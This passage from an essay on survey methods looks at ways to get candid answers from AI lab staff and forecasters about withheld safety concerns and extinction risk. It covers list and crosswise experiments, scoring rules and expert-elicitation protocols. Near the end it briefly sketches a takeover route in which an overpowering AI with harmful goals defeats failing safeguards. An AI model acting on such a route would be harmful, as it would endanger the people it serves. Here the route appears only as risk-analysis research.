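λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p) = 1 − p + π(2p − 1)

Solving for π gives

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

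If 65% report "same", π is (0.65 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.5 − 1), or 20%. If nobody had withheld a concern, 75% would report "same", because that is the share whose mothers were born in the other nine months. The formula doesn't work when p is one half, because half of the staff would then report "same" no matter how many had withheld a concern.

With 738 people, the margin of error in this example is about 7 points, half that of the list experiment. The method is more precise partly because it protects people less. Among those who report "different", 43% have withheld a concern, compared with 20% of the whole staff. A manager who saw an engineer's report would therefore have some reason to suspect them, and one who also knew when the engineer's mother was born could work out the answer. The harmless question therefore has to be about a fact that the employer can't look up.

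### People who falsely appear to say yes

Researchers have often judged these methods by whether they produce more admissions than a direct question, on the plausible assumption that people rarely confess to embarrassing things they haven't done. *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) tested this assumption by asking 1,685 members of a German online panel about two things that almost nobody in Germany has experienced: receiving a donated organ and having Chagas disease, a tropical infection.

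When asked directly, none of the 548 people who answered the organ question said yes, and two of 547 reported the disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%. In the same survey, the crosswise estimate of heavy drinking was 12 percentage points higher than the direct one. Without the implausible organ and disease estimates, that difference would have looked like evidence that people answered more honestly under the crosswise method.

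Careless answers can cause such errors. If someone chooses at random, the chance of "same" is one half, which the formula treats as a person with a 50% chance of having withheld a concern. When a share r of respondents answers at random, the expected estimate is therefore

(1 − r)π + r/2

Suppose that nobody has withheld a concern, but 10% answer at random because they are in a hurry. The other 90% report "same" three quarters of the time, so λ is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.725. The formula then gives (0.725 + 0.25 − 1) / (−0.5), which is 5%. In a company of 2,000, that would be a false estimate of 100 employees withholding concerns.

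Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, found that crosswise estimates averaged 4.88 percentage points higher than estimates from direct questions across 141 items. For a rare behaviour, random answers from about one person in ten would produce a gap of that size even if the method made nobody more honest.

In *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, Wolter and Diekmann compared both methods with direct questions in surveys of 2,607 German students and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel. They asked about organ transplants, Chagas disease and dengue fever. The crosswise method gave false positive rates of 5% to 15%, and 10.7% overall. The list experiment did better, with only one of its six estimates clearly above zero (9.6% for transplants in the Swiss panel).

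Rushing explained part of the crosswise error in Switzerland, where 58% of those using the method spent less than 30 seconds on its instructions. It didn't explain the students' errors. The harmless questions were also a problem in both surveys, because the answers didn't always match the birth statistics. For example, about 20% of fathers should have been born in the first six days of a month, but 30% of the Swiss respondents who were asked directly said their father was.

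A small error in p can greatly distort the estimate. If researchers assume that p is 0.25 when 30% of people would say yes to the harmless question, a true rate of zero appears as 10%. When Wolter and Diekmann used the shares that people had reported, the students' false positives were no longer distinguishable from zero, though some remained in the Swiss data. Asking people to admit that they had clicked at random didn't help much, and fewer than 5% did so.

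List experiments have also failed such tests. Wolter and Diekmann cite a list experiment that implied that 12% of respondents had been invited to dinner by Singapore's prime minister. They also describe a comparison with official voting records in New Zealand and London. The list experiment got no more non-voters to admit that they hadn't voted than the direct question did, and it made more voters appear not to have voted. This error raised the estimated number of non-voters, so the overall result looked more accurate than the direct question's.

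An older method, randomised response, uses a die or another source of chance to hide individual answers. An engineer might roll the die in private, say "yes" if it shows one, "no" if it shows six, and tell the truth otherwise. Wolter and Diekmann report that Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, ran a test that could check individual answers and found false positives with the crosswise method but not with the classic versions of randomised response. But people who distrust the procedure can say "no" whatever the die shows, which makes the behaviour look rarer than it is.

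*Handle with care*, which examines the list experiment and the crosswise method, repeats a warning that such techniques demand more mental effort than direct questions. AI researchers are probably better than most people at following the instructions, though they may be just as impatient. A survey of an AI lab's staff could check for false positives by including a statement that cannot be true, such as "I worked at this company in 2005" at a company founded in 2015. If the method estimates that 6% of staff worked there in 2005, its estimate that 8% have withheld a safety concern means very little.

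These methods are also better suited to withheld concerns than to extinction risk, because people who misreport a withheld concern probably all do so in the same direction. If the statement were "I think the chance of extinction from AI is above 10%", some employees might hide their agreement from a manager while others pretended to agree because their friends are worried. Comparing a list experiment with direct answers would show only the net effect of this misreporting. If 10% of the staff falsely agreed and another 10% falsely disagreed, the two estimates would match even though one employee in five had misreported.

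### Deliberate hints

Hiding individual answers doesn't stop people from trying to give researchers the result they seem to want. Researchers can find out how much such demand effects could matter by making their wishes explicit. In our example, they would ask a third of the staff directly whether they had withheld a concern, without any hint. They would tell another third that they expected people to report more withheld concerns than usual, and the last third that they expected fewer.

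Suppose that 20% say yes without a hint, 23% with the upward hint and 18% with the downward one. The answer free of demand effects should then lie between 18% and 23%, provided that people tend to follow the hints and that the hints are at least as strong as any clues already in the survey. If the hinted groups instead gave 8% and 45%, the result could depend heavily on what respondents thought the researchers wanted.

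De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) proposed this technique in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* and tried it on 11 standard economics tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger. When they hinted mildly at what they expected, the upper and lower bounds were only 0.13 standard deviations apart on average. When they told participants that a particular choice would do the researchers a favour, the gap grew to about 0.6. If estimates of extinction risk had a standard deviation of 20 points, these gaps would be 2.6 and 12 points.

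Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments online with more than 12,000 participants. They told some participants what the researchers expected to find, but this didn't change the results. Even paying people to confirm the hypothesis had no consistent effect. Respondents may not know how to produce the expected result, because each sees only one version of an experiment and the result is a difference between versions.

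Employees answering a staff survey can tell more easily than the online participants which result the researchers would welcome, as they could in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6. The online participants also had no reason to care what happened to the researchers, whereas employees may own shares in the company and like the colleagues who built the model. So although the small effects in these two studies are good evidence about surveys run by strangers, they are weak evidence about surveys run by employers.

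A company could measure the effect of its own wording by giving a random half of its staff a survey with a neutral title and introduction. Explicit hints would be safer coming from an outside team, because employees might take "we expect low answers" as an order if it came from the company. Whoever gives them, the hints would bound only the bias that comes from wanting to please the people running the survey, since an engineer who fears that her answer will leak would stay guarded in all three groups.

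### What people think their colleagues believe

People may also keep quiet because they wrongly believe that few colleagues agree with them. Suppose 60 of a team's 100 engineers think their company is moving too fast, but each guesses that only 20 do. Most say nothing in meetings, and everyone takes the silence as further evidence that few people are worried.

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) looked for such misjudgements among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, respondents said whether they agreed with a series of contested statements, then guessed what share of the field would agree. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the main NLP venues in three years, about 5% of those eligible. The table shows four of the largest gaps between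 guessed and actual agreement.

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| NLP focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests of performance) | 65% | 88% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 47% | 25% |

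The first gap was the largest in the survey. A researcher who doubted that bigger models would solve everything might have thought that only about half the field agreed with her, when five in six of the respondents who took a side did. Michael and colleagues suggest that a young researcher may avoid a topic she considers important because she expects reviewers to dismiss it. Respondents also underestimated how many of their peers thought that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value. The share was 67%, 19 points more than they had guessed. Michael and colleagues think this may be because critics are less likely to voice such views in public.

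The gaps don't prove that anyone was hiding an opinion. People who have no idea what others think tend to guess about 50%, and three of the four average guesses in the table are within three points of that. Someone who guessed 50% every time would have been off by an average of 32 points across these four statements, and the respondents were off by 26. This habit may also explain some of their accurate guesses. They guessed that 49% would agree that a model trained only on text could understand language, and 51% did.

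Publicity is another possible cause. In 2022, companies were announcing ever larger language models and enthusiasts for scaling got a lot of attention, so researchers could have overestimated the number of enthusiasts even if every sceptic had spoken freely to colleagues. Michael and colleagues explain the interdisciplinary gap differently. Many researchers may like the idea of learning from linguistics or psychology but not know how to get useful results from it, so they publish little such work and others conclude that they aren't interested.

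The guesses may also have been closer to the views of the whole field than to those of the people who replied. Respondents guessed what all eligible researchers thought, but 58% of the replies came from the United States, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. The imbalance between universities and industry can't fully explain the gap, since 68% of respondents in industry also wanted more interdisciplinary work, well above the guess of 53%. But researchers who didn't reply could differ from respondents in other ways.

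Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder comparison, so the share who were seriously worried may have been higher. While 58% considered artificial general intelligence an important concern, respondents were well aware that the field was divided over it. Michael and colleagues don't single out the catastrophe statement as one that the field misjudged.

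For laboratory staff, the guesses would be most useful alongside a list experiment. Suppose that 10% of employees say they have withheld a safety concern but guess, on average, that 30% of their colleagues have. They may be hiding their own silence, or they may think too badly of their colleagues. A list estimate near 30% would support the first explanation and one near 10% the second, provided that enough people took part. (Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule, uses such guesses to reward candid answers.)

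Asking employees whether they know *anyone* who has withheld a concern would be less useful, because if one engineer confides in ten colleagues, all ten can truthfully say yes about the same case.

### Skipped questions and vague answers

Skipping a question is the simplest way to avoid it. Suppose 10% of employees leave the question about withheld concerns blank, and 30% of the others say yes. If none of those who skipped it had withheld a concern, the true share would be 27%, and if all of them had, it would be 37%. The share is below half in both cases, but this calculation doesn't account for people who falsely answer "no".

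A blank answer may mean that the respondent was afraid, uninformed, bored or annoyed by the wording. Michael and colleagues made these reasons easier to tell apart by offering three ways to decline: the question was ill-posed, the respondent didn't know enough, or the respondent preferred not to say. Together, these three options made up less than 20% of the answers to every statement, and less than 10% for three quarters of the statements. Lack of information was the most common reason. A frightened respondent might still choose "I don't know enough", because "prefer not to say" can look like an admission.

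A low rate of skipped questions doesn't prove that respondents are candid. ESPAI respondents rarely skipped the questions they saw, but someone who wants to hide a high estimate of extinction risk can write 1%, which attracts less attention than a blank. In a staff survey with names attached, a blank may be the most conspicuous answer. A blank can also disappear during analysis, as one did in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6.

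Vague answers are even harder to interpret. "There are serious challenges" might come from an engineer who privately thinks the risk is 30%, or from one who has no idea. An interviewer could ask for a range. Someone who is uncertain might say "between 1% and 40%", while someone who is guarded might still refuse to give any figure. The interviewer could also ask about other subjects. If the same engineer readily estimates when the next model will be finished and how much it will cost, her vagueness about catastrophe is more likely to be caution, though she may just know more about those subjects.

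### Named and anonymous versions

Both signs are more informative if the team varies the risk of being candid. It could ask a randomly chosen half of the staff to sign their answers and promise the rest anonymity. If 12% of the first group and 4% of the second skip the extinction question, concern about being identified probably explains the 8-point gap, as long as chance can be ruled out and similar people took part in both groups. Ignorance is unlikely to explain it, because uninformed employees should be equally common in each group. People who code the answers for vagueness shouldn't know which group they came from, because they may read caution into answers where they expect it.

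The same experiment can measure guarded answers directly. With 738 people split evenly and about 30% saying yes, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 7 percentage points, half that of a list experiment with the same number of people. Respondents also don't have to count statements or remember a parent's birthday. For most laboratory surveys, this experiment would be the better first test.

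This design depends on employees believing the promise of anonymity. If 10% of each group admit to withholding a concern, they may have nothing to hide, or the half promised anonymity may suspect that the company can trace their answers. They have good reason to suspect this if the questionnaire also asks for team, job title and years of service. An outside team would be more convincing if it left out such questions and never gave the company individual answers. It could add a list experiment for employees who still had doubts, because a count of "three" is safe even if someone traces it.

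ESPAI, the London survey and Anthropic's staff surveys relied on direct questions, and their published accounts describe no list experiment, crosswise question or deliberate hint. No AI company appears to have published results from using one of these designs on its own staff. The large surveys of researchers could use these designs most easily. With the 2023 ESPAI's 2,778 participants, a list experiment with two lists per person would have had a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But most of those researchers don't work for the companies building the most capable models, and they probably risk less by answering candidly than the people who do.

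## Scoring rules and elicitation protocols

Anonymity and list experiments make it safer for experts to be candid. Organisers can also try to encourage candour by rewarding experts for good answers. Forecasting tournaments do this for elections and economic data, but nobody could score forecasts or hand out rewards after human extinction, so other methods score an expert's answer against other people's answers. These methods can encourage effort, and perhaps honesty, but they can't correct a bias that everyone shares.

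### Paying for accurate forecasts

Tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, she expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe, whatever other forecasters do. The Brier score is proper. Its penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 10% expects a penalty of 0.09 if she reports 10%, and 0.10 if she reports 0% or 20%.

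Suppose the question is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. If it does, nobody will be there to apply the penalty, so the first term disappears, and the remaining term, (1 − q)p², is smallest when p is zero. A forecaster who cared only about her score would report 0% even if she thought extinction was 90% likely. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives a more ordinary example. An employee who will be paid for her forecast only after the end of the quarter has a strong incentive to say the firm won't go bankrupt before then.

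Delay also weakens the incentive to answer honestly. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a prize of $100 in 2100 is worth less than $3 today. But Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still works if there is only a small chance that organisers will check each answer. If they will check one forecast in ten and nobody knows which, honesty is the best strategy for all ten. Extinction forecasts are different because organisers can check them only if extinction doesn't happen.

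### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a scoring method that needs no outcome, called Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the others will choose each option. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

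The average is a geometric mean, which is the usual average taken on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that 30% of a company's engineers say they have withheld a safety concern, and everyone predicted that 15% would say so. Those who said "yes" score ln(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69. Those who said "no" score ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. The full method also scores the predictions, so that people have a reason to make them carefully.

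The method relies on people treating their own experience as evidence about others. Suppose that engineers who have withheld a concern expect 40% of the staff to report doing so, those who haven't expect 20%, and everyone knows about this difference. An engineer who has withheld a concern believes the true share is 40%, but she expects the geometric average of the predictions to be about 26%, because most of her colleagues will predict 20%. She therefore expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. The table gives the score each kind of engineer expects.

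| The engineer's true answer | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Has withheld a concern | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| Has not withheld one | −0.14 | 0.06 |

Both respondents do better by telling the truth, even though one believes she is in the minority. Paying people for choosing the most popular answer would have encouraged her to lie.

The proof that the Bayesian truth serum rewards honesty assumes that everyone else answers honestly, that people start from the same beliefs and update them by the rules of probability, and that the sample is too large for one person to affect the totals. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, because people who give the same answer often make quite different predictions about how others will answer.

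The method could fail when an engineer believes that few colleagues share her worries. If she expects 5% of them to say "yes" and thinks they will predict 10%, she expects a score of −0.69 for truthfully answering "yes" and 0.05 for falsely answering "no". Lehmann adds that groups can also settle on untruthful answers that score at least as well as honest ones, which is a particular problem if colleagues share a reason to be guarded.

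### Testing the truth serum

Weaver and Prelec tested the method with 133 people, who said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. Some participants were told that a new scoring method rewarded honesty and that everyone in the top-scoring third would earn $25. The others could win $25 in a random draw. The first group claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the second, but about as many real ones. The method worked even when participants also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to know.

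Lehmann objects that this and most similar experiments mainly tested the effect of an announcement. The researchers told people that honesty would be rewarded but didn't explain how, so the same message might have worked without any scoring. He calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it improves accuracy slightly but reliably. The evidence that the scoring itself works is weaker. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people who received no explanation but saw their scores as they went along gradually claimed to recognize fewer invented items.

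Telling respondents that honesty will pay can greatly reduce social desirability bias. In another experiment by Weaver and Prelec, which Lehmann describes, people giving away real money donated 44% of their earnings. People asked only what they would give said 77%, but those also told that honesty would pay said 47%. In a similar study of votes on donations, by Barrage and Lee, the announcement closed less than half of the gap and affected only women and inexperienced participants. That is discouraging for surveys of AI researchers, who are mostly men and often answer questionnaires.

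A cash prize also makes it harder for laboratory staff to remain anonymous, because organisers need to know whom to pay. Staff who fear for their jobs are unlikely to risk being identified for $25.

### Psychologists' questionable practices

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec avoided that problem in a survey of American psychologists by giving the money to charity. They emailed 5,964 academics and got 2,155 responses (36%). Participants said anonymously whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. The researchers told some participants that the size of a donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, and told the control group only that they would make a donation. The table shows five of the practices.

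| Practice | Admitted by control group | Admitted with truth incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything a study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Given the ten comparisons, only the increases for unexpected findings and stopping early were clearly larger than chance would produce. Excluding falsification, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%, a modest effect in line with the small biases that Blair and colleagues found in most direct questions. The incentive tended to increase admissions more for practices that respondents considered harder to defend, as we would expect if it reduced lying.

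The researchers then combined admissions with respondents' guesses about their colleagues, which gave higher estimates. They estimated that about 9% of psychologists had falsified data, though only 1.7% had admitted it. The accuracy of these estimates depends on whether the guesses were well informed, and scoring the admissions doesn't test that.

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, argue that several of the survey's questions were ambiguous. A careful scientist who runs many routine checks can't report them all, so she might admit to leaving out measurements without having hidden anything. They also object that the survey treated the share of people who had *ever* done something as a measure of how common it was. If everyone has lied at least once but only 1% of statements are lies, the prevalence of lying is 1%, not 100%.

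Fiedler and Schwarz asked 1,138 German psychologists whether they had ever engaged in each of ten practices and, if so, for what share of their published findings. Although 47% had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, this affected only about 10% of findings. Across the ten practices, the share of people who admitted to a practice was about five times the share of findings it affected. The two surveys' admission rates aren't directly comparable, because seven of the questions were reworded and the respondents came from another country. But the share of people who have ever done something is still different from how often it happens. For example, a laboratory may hear about nearly all of its staff's safety concerns even if 40% of them have withheld one at some point.

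A truth serum can't repair an ambiguous question, because people can interpret the question differently and still answer honestly. It also isn't designed for strategic answers. Lehmann's review assumes that experts care only about their reward and not about what the organisers do with the information. An engineer who writes 30% because she wants new laws doesn't fit this assumption, and may be willing to accept a lower score.

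### Reciprocal scoring

Bayesian truth serum requires respondents to choose from a list. For numerical forecasts, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good track records into two separate teams. Each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and report its best guesses, her best strategy is to do the same.

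Karger and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this scheme with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They would answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. If they win a prize only when all three answers match, they could agree on any of these numbers. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too to match her answer.

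The same reasoning applies to candour. Suppose an engineer believes the risk of extinction is 20% but expects the other team to report 3%. To maximise her reward, she should also report 3%, whether the other team believes that number or is being guarded. Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters will copy a bias they expect in others, and recommend choosing people known for accuracy. However, someone who has forecast elections accurately may not be candid about her employer's product.

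The method can also discourage people from using private information. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large team could find an untranslated article this way, but not an unreleased model's test results, which laboratory staff can't share with outsiders.

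In a randomised test with 1,284 online participants, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as scoring against real outcomes, and both did better than asking without an incentive. But Lehmann points out that participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, which the organisers scored against reality, rather than each other's. The test therefore shows that predicting a reliable group can encourage effort, not that two groups with the same bias will correct each other.

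### The persuasion tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied reciprocal scoring to forecasts of human extinction. Over several months, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts gave probabilities, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers. They also predicted other participants' answers. For outcomes too distant to check, the organisers rewarded accurate predictions of those answers, so participants could give their own estimates separately without needing to match anyone else's.

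Months of argument changed few minds, even though the organisers also offered money for persuading others. At the end, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. In a 2023 follow-up, the institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spend eight weeks working through their differences. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which reduced the ratio between them from 250 to about 170.

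The gap between experts and superforecasters persisted after they heard each other's arguments, which counts against the idea that they disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard them. It also counts against strong pressure to conform, since people eager to please the other side would have moved toward its view. But participants may still not have been fully candid, because experts known for being worried and superforecasters known for being cautious may both find it embarrassing to change their forecasts.

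### A panel that predicts itself

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, and people who work on AI policy or in the AI industry, but only 20 worked at five leading AI companies.

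One of the first questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. Such descriptions are hard to check objectively, so to get forecasts it could score, the institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. But when it published the results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked about the share of panellists who would choose that scenario.

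A critic objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. Similarly, two panellists could both answer 23% for the rapid-progress scenario while holding very different beliefs. One might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so rapid that every panellist would choose that scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody would. The other might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

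The question also left people unsure what kind of prediction to give. Someone might see a 51% chance of unmistakably rapid progress and otherwise expect almost none. Depending on how she read the question, she could answer 100%, which is the most likely vote, or 51%, which is the average over both possibilities.

One of the report's authors initially defended the wording as a form of intersubjective resolution, in which a group's later judgement stands in for an objective outcome. That defence is a good reason to ask the question, but the answer is still not a probability. By early December, after the original claim had been public for several weeks, the institute had corrected its report and announcement to state that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario.

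The critic also disliked the available scenarios, because even the slow-progress one described AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Panellists who expected less had to choose "slow" as the best match, and the description may have made rapid progress seem more normal. The author who had defended the wording replied, in a personal capacity, that "best matching" covered such views and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this.

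A later question avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert answered 80% and expected this agreement by 2050 if it happens. The answer is a probability because a majority either agrees or doesn't, but it is still the probability of a vote. A panellist who expects such systems to exist but thinks her colleagues will refuse to admit it should give a lower number than her probability that they will exist.

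Surveying the same people repeatedly also helps separate changes of opinion from changes in who replies. In the first survey and again about nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New recruits can't explain these increases, though the people who stayed on the panel may differ from those who left.

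### Four protocols for expert judgement

Structured protocols are meant to reduce bias through the procedure, with or without a reward. Most were originally developed for subjects such as engineering, the environment and medicine.

| Protocol | What the experts do | Where the final figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again | Usually the median of the last round |
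| IDEA | Estimate alone, discuss their differences, and estimate again in private | The average of the second estimates |
| SHELF | Estimate alone, then discuss the evidence with a facilitator | A range of probabilities that the group agrees on |
| Cooke's method | Answer test questions as well as the real ones | An average that gives more weight to experts who did well on the test |

The Delphi method mainly reduces deference to important people. If a student writes 20% and a famous professor writes 1%, the others see both numbers without knowing whose they are. But the organisers may still know, so an employee has little extra protection if her company runs the exercise. The summary of the group's answers can also create pressure to conform. Someone who moves from 20% to 5% after seeing a median of 3% may have learned something, or may just dislike being an outlier.

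IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Because experts record a private estimate before the discussion, organisers can measure how much the discussion changed their answers, which wasn't possible in Gates's interviews. The discussion can also reveal misunderstandings. If one expert counts only extinction as a catastrophe and another includes any permanent loss of human potential, they can agree on a definition before answering again. However, experts learn their colleagues' views during the discussion, and a confident speaker can still influence the second estimates.

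SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, has the group agree on a single answer. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The method reduces overconfidence by making experts explain their ranges and consider how they could be wrong. The question about an observer may also make candour easier, because an employee can argue that an observer would take a 20% risk seriously without saying that she believes it herself.

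SHELF is still quite vulnerable to interviewer effects because one facilitator guides the whole discussion. Senior participants can also still dominate it. Consensus can hide disagreement too. If half of a group puts the risk at 0.1% and the other half at 20%, as in the 2023 follow-up to the tournament, an agreed figure of 5% would not reflect anyone's opinion.

### Seed questions and Cooke's weights

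The fourth protocol, developed by Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who perform well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each seed question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, below the middle figure 50% of the time and below the high figure 95% of the time.

With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 in these four intervals. If five true values fall in each interval instead, her ranges are far too narrow. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least that badly by chance, which is about one in 7,000 in this example. An expert with the ideal counts scores 1.

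An expert could achieve good calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score that rises as the ranges get narrower:

weight = calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration is below a chosen threshold get no weight. The method reduces the influence of fame and overconfidence, because neither helps an expert score well on the seed questions.

Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions doesn't detect guarded or strategic answers. An expert can answer every seed question honestly, knowing that the organisers will check her answers, and then shade her estimate of extinction risk, which they can't check. Good performance may make this more damaging because it gives her estimate more weight. Suppose three experts believe the risk is 15%, 10% and 5%. The first did best on the seed questions and gets a weight of 60%, while the others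 get 20% each. If all three answer honestly, the weighted average is 12%. If the first expert says 1% instead of 15%, it falls to 3.6%. With equal weights, the same answer would lower the average only from 10% to 5.3%.

Seed questions also need to resemble the real question, and knowing how quickly AI will improve is different from knowing whether people will keep control of it. The 2022 tournament included predictions about AI's performance on four standard tests, which the institute compared with the results in 2025. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and AI experts 24.6%. Weighting people by these answers would favour the AI experts, who were also more worried about extinction. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the near-term questions, and people's accuracy didn't predict their long-term risk estimates.

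LEAP can supply newer seed questions. In its spring 2026 survey, experts predicted how long a programming task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. With more than seven months left in the year, the experts' forecast was probably too low. This is evidence about how well they forecast progress, but not about whether they were candid about danger.

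### Experts with a stake in the answer

Gilberto Montibeller and Detlof von Winterfeldt (2015) distinguish mistakes in reasoning from motivational biases, in which what people want influences their judgements. An expert may understate the risk of a project she hopes will succeed, or overstate a danger because she wants others to be careful. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt warn that motivational biases are especially hard to correct. Training in probability, for example, won't help someone who already knows her real estimate and doesn't want to reveal it.

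Excluding everyone with a stake is rarely practical for AI risk, because it would remove many of the people who know the systems best. Guidance on elicitation therefore usually recommends disclosing interests. These would include shares and job offers for laboratory staff, grants that depend on concern about AI risk for safety researchers, and strong public predictions for both groups. Disclosure lets readers compare the answers of people with different interests, but it doesn't make individual answers more honest. It may also identify people who were promised anonymity, so organisers might publish only broad categories of interest.

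Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also recommend including experts with different points of view. Suppose everyone on a panel believes the risk is 15%, but company employees report 5% and campaigners report 25%. With equal numbers of each, the average is still 15%. But biases need not be the same size, and people who sincerely believe 5% and 25% would give the same answers. A balanced panel prevents one interest from dominating the result but can't show who is misreporting their beliefs.

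In the first three LEAP surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists made similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 20. This counts against large biases tied to profession, at least on questions about AI's progress. But the panel included so few employees of leading companies that their views could differ noticeably without affecting the industry average much, and none of the surveys focused on extinction.

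Another recommendation is to divide a difficult question into smaller ones. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, organisers could ask how likely people are to build AI that could overpower humanity, how likely that AI is to have harmful goals if they do, how likely safeguards are then to fail, and how likely that failure is to kill everyone. Multiplying these four probabilities gives the risk from this one route. Experts can then see which steps they disagree about, and an AI company employee may find it easier to admit that safeguards could fail than to predict human extinction.

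Dividing the question into steps can also hide a bias by spreading it across several answers. If an expert believes that each of four steps has a 60% probability, the overall risk is 0.6⁴, or 13%. If she reports 50% for each step, every answer looks reasonable, but the overall risk falls to 6%, less than half of what she believes. Organisers can ask for the overall risk separately and have her explain any inconsistency.

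Survey designers can also ask for written reasons, as LEAP does. Its first three surveys produced 1.7 million words of explanation. Reasons take longer to invent than numbers, and outsiders can sometimes check them even when they can't check the forecast. If an engineer says the risk is 1% because her company's tests would detect a dangerous model, someone else can find out what those tests have missed.
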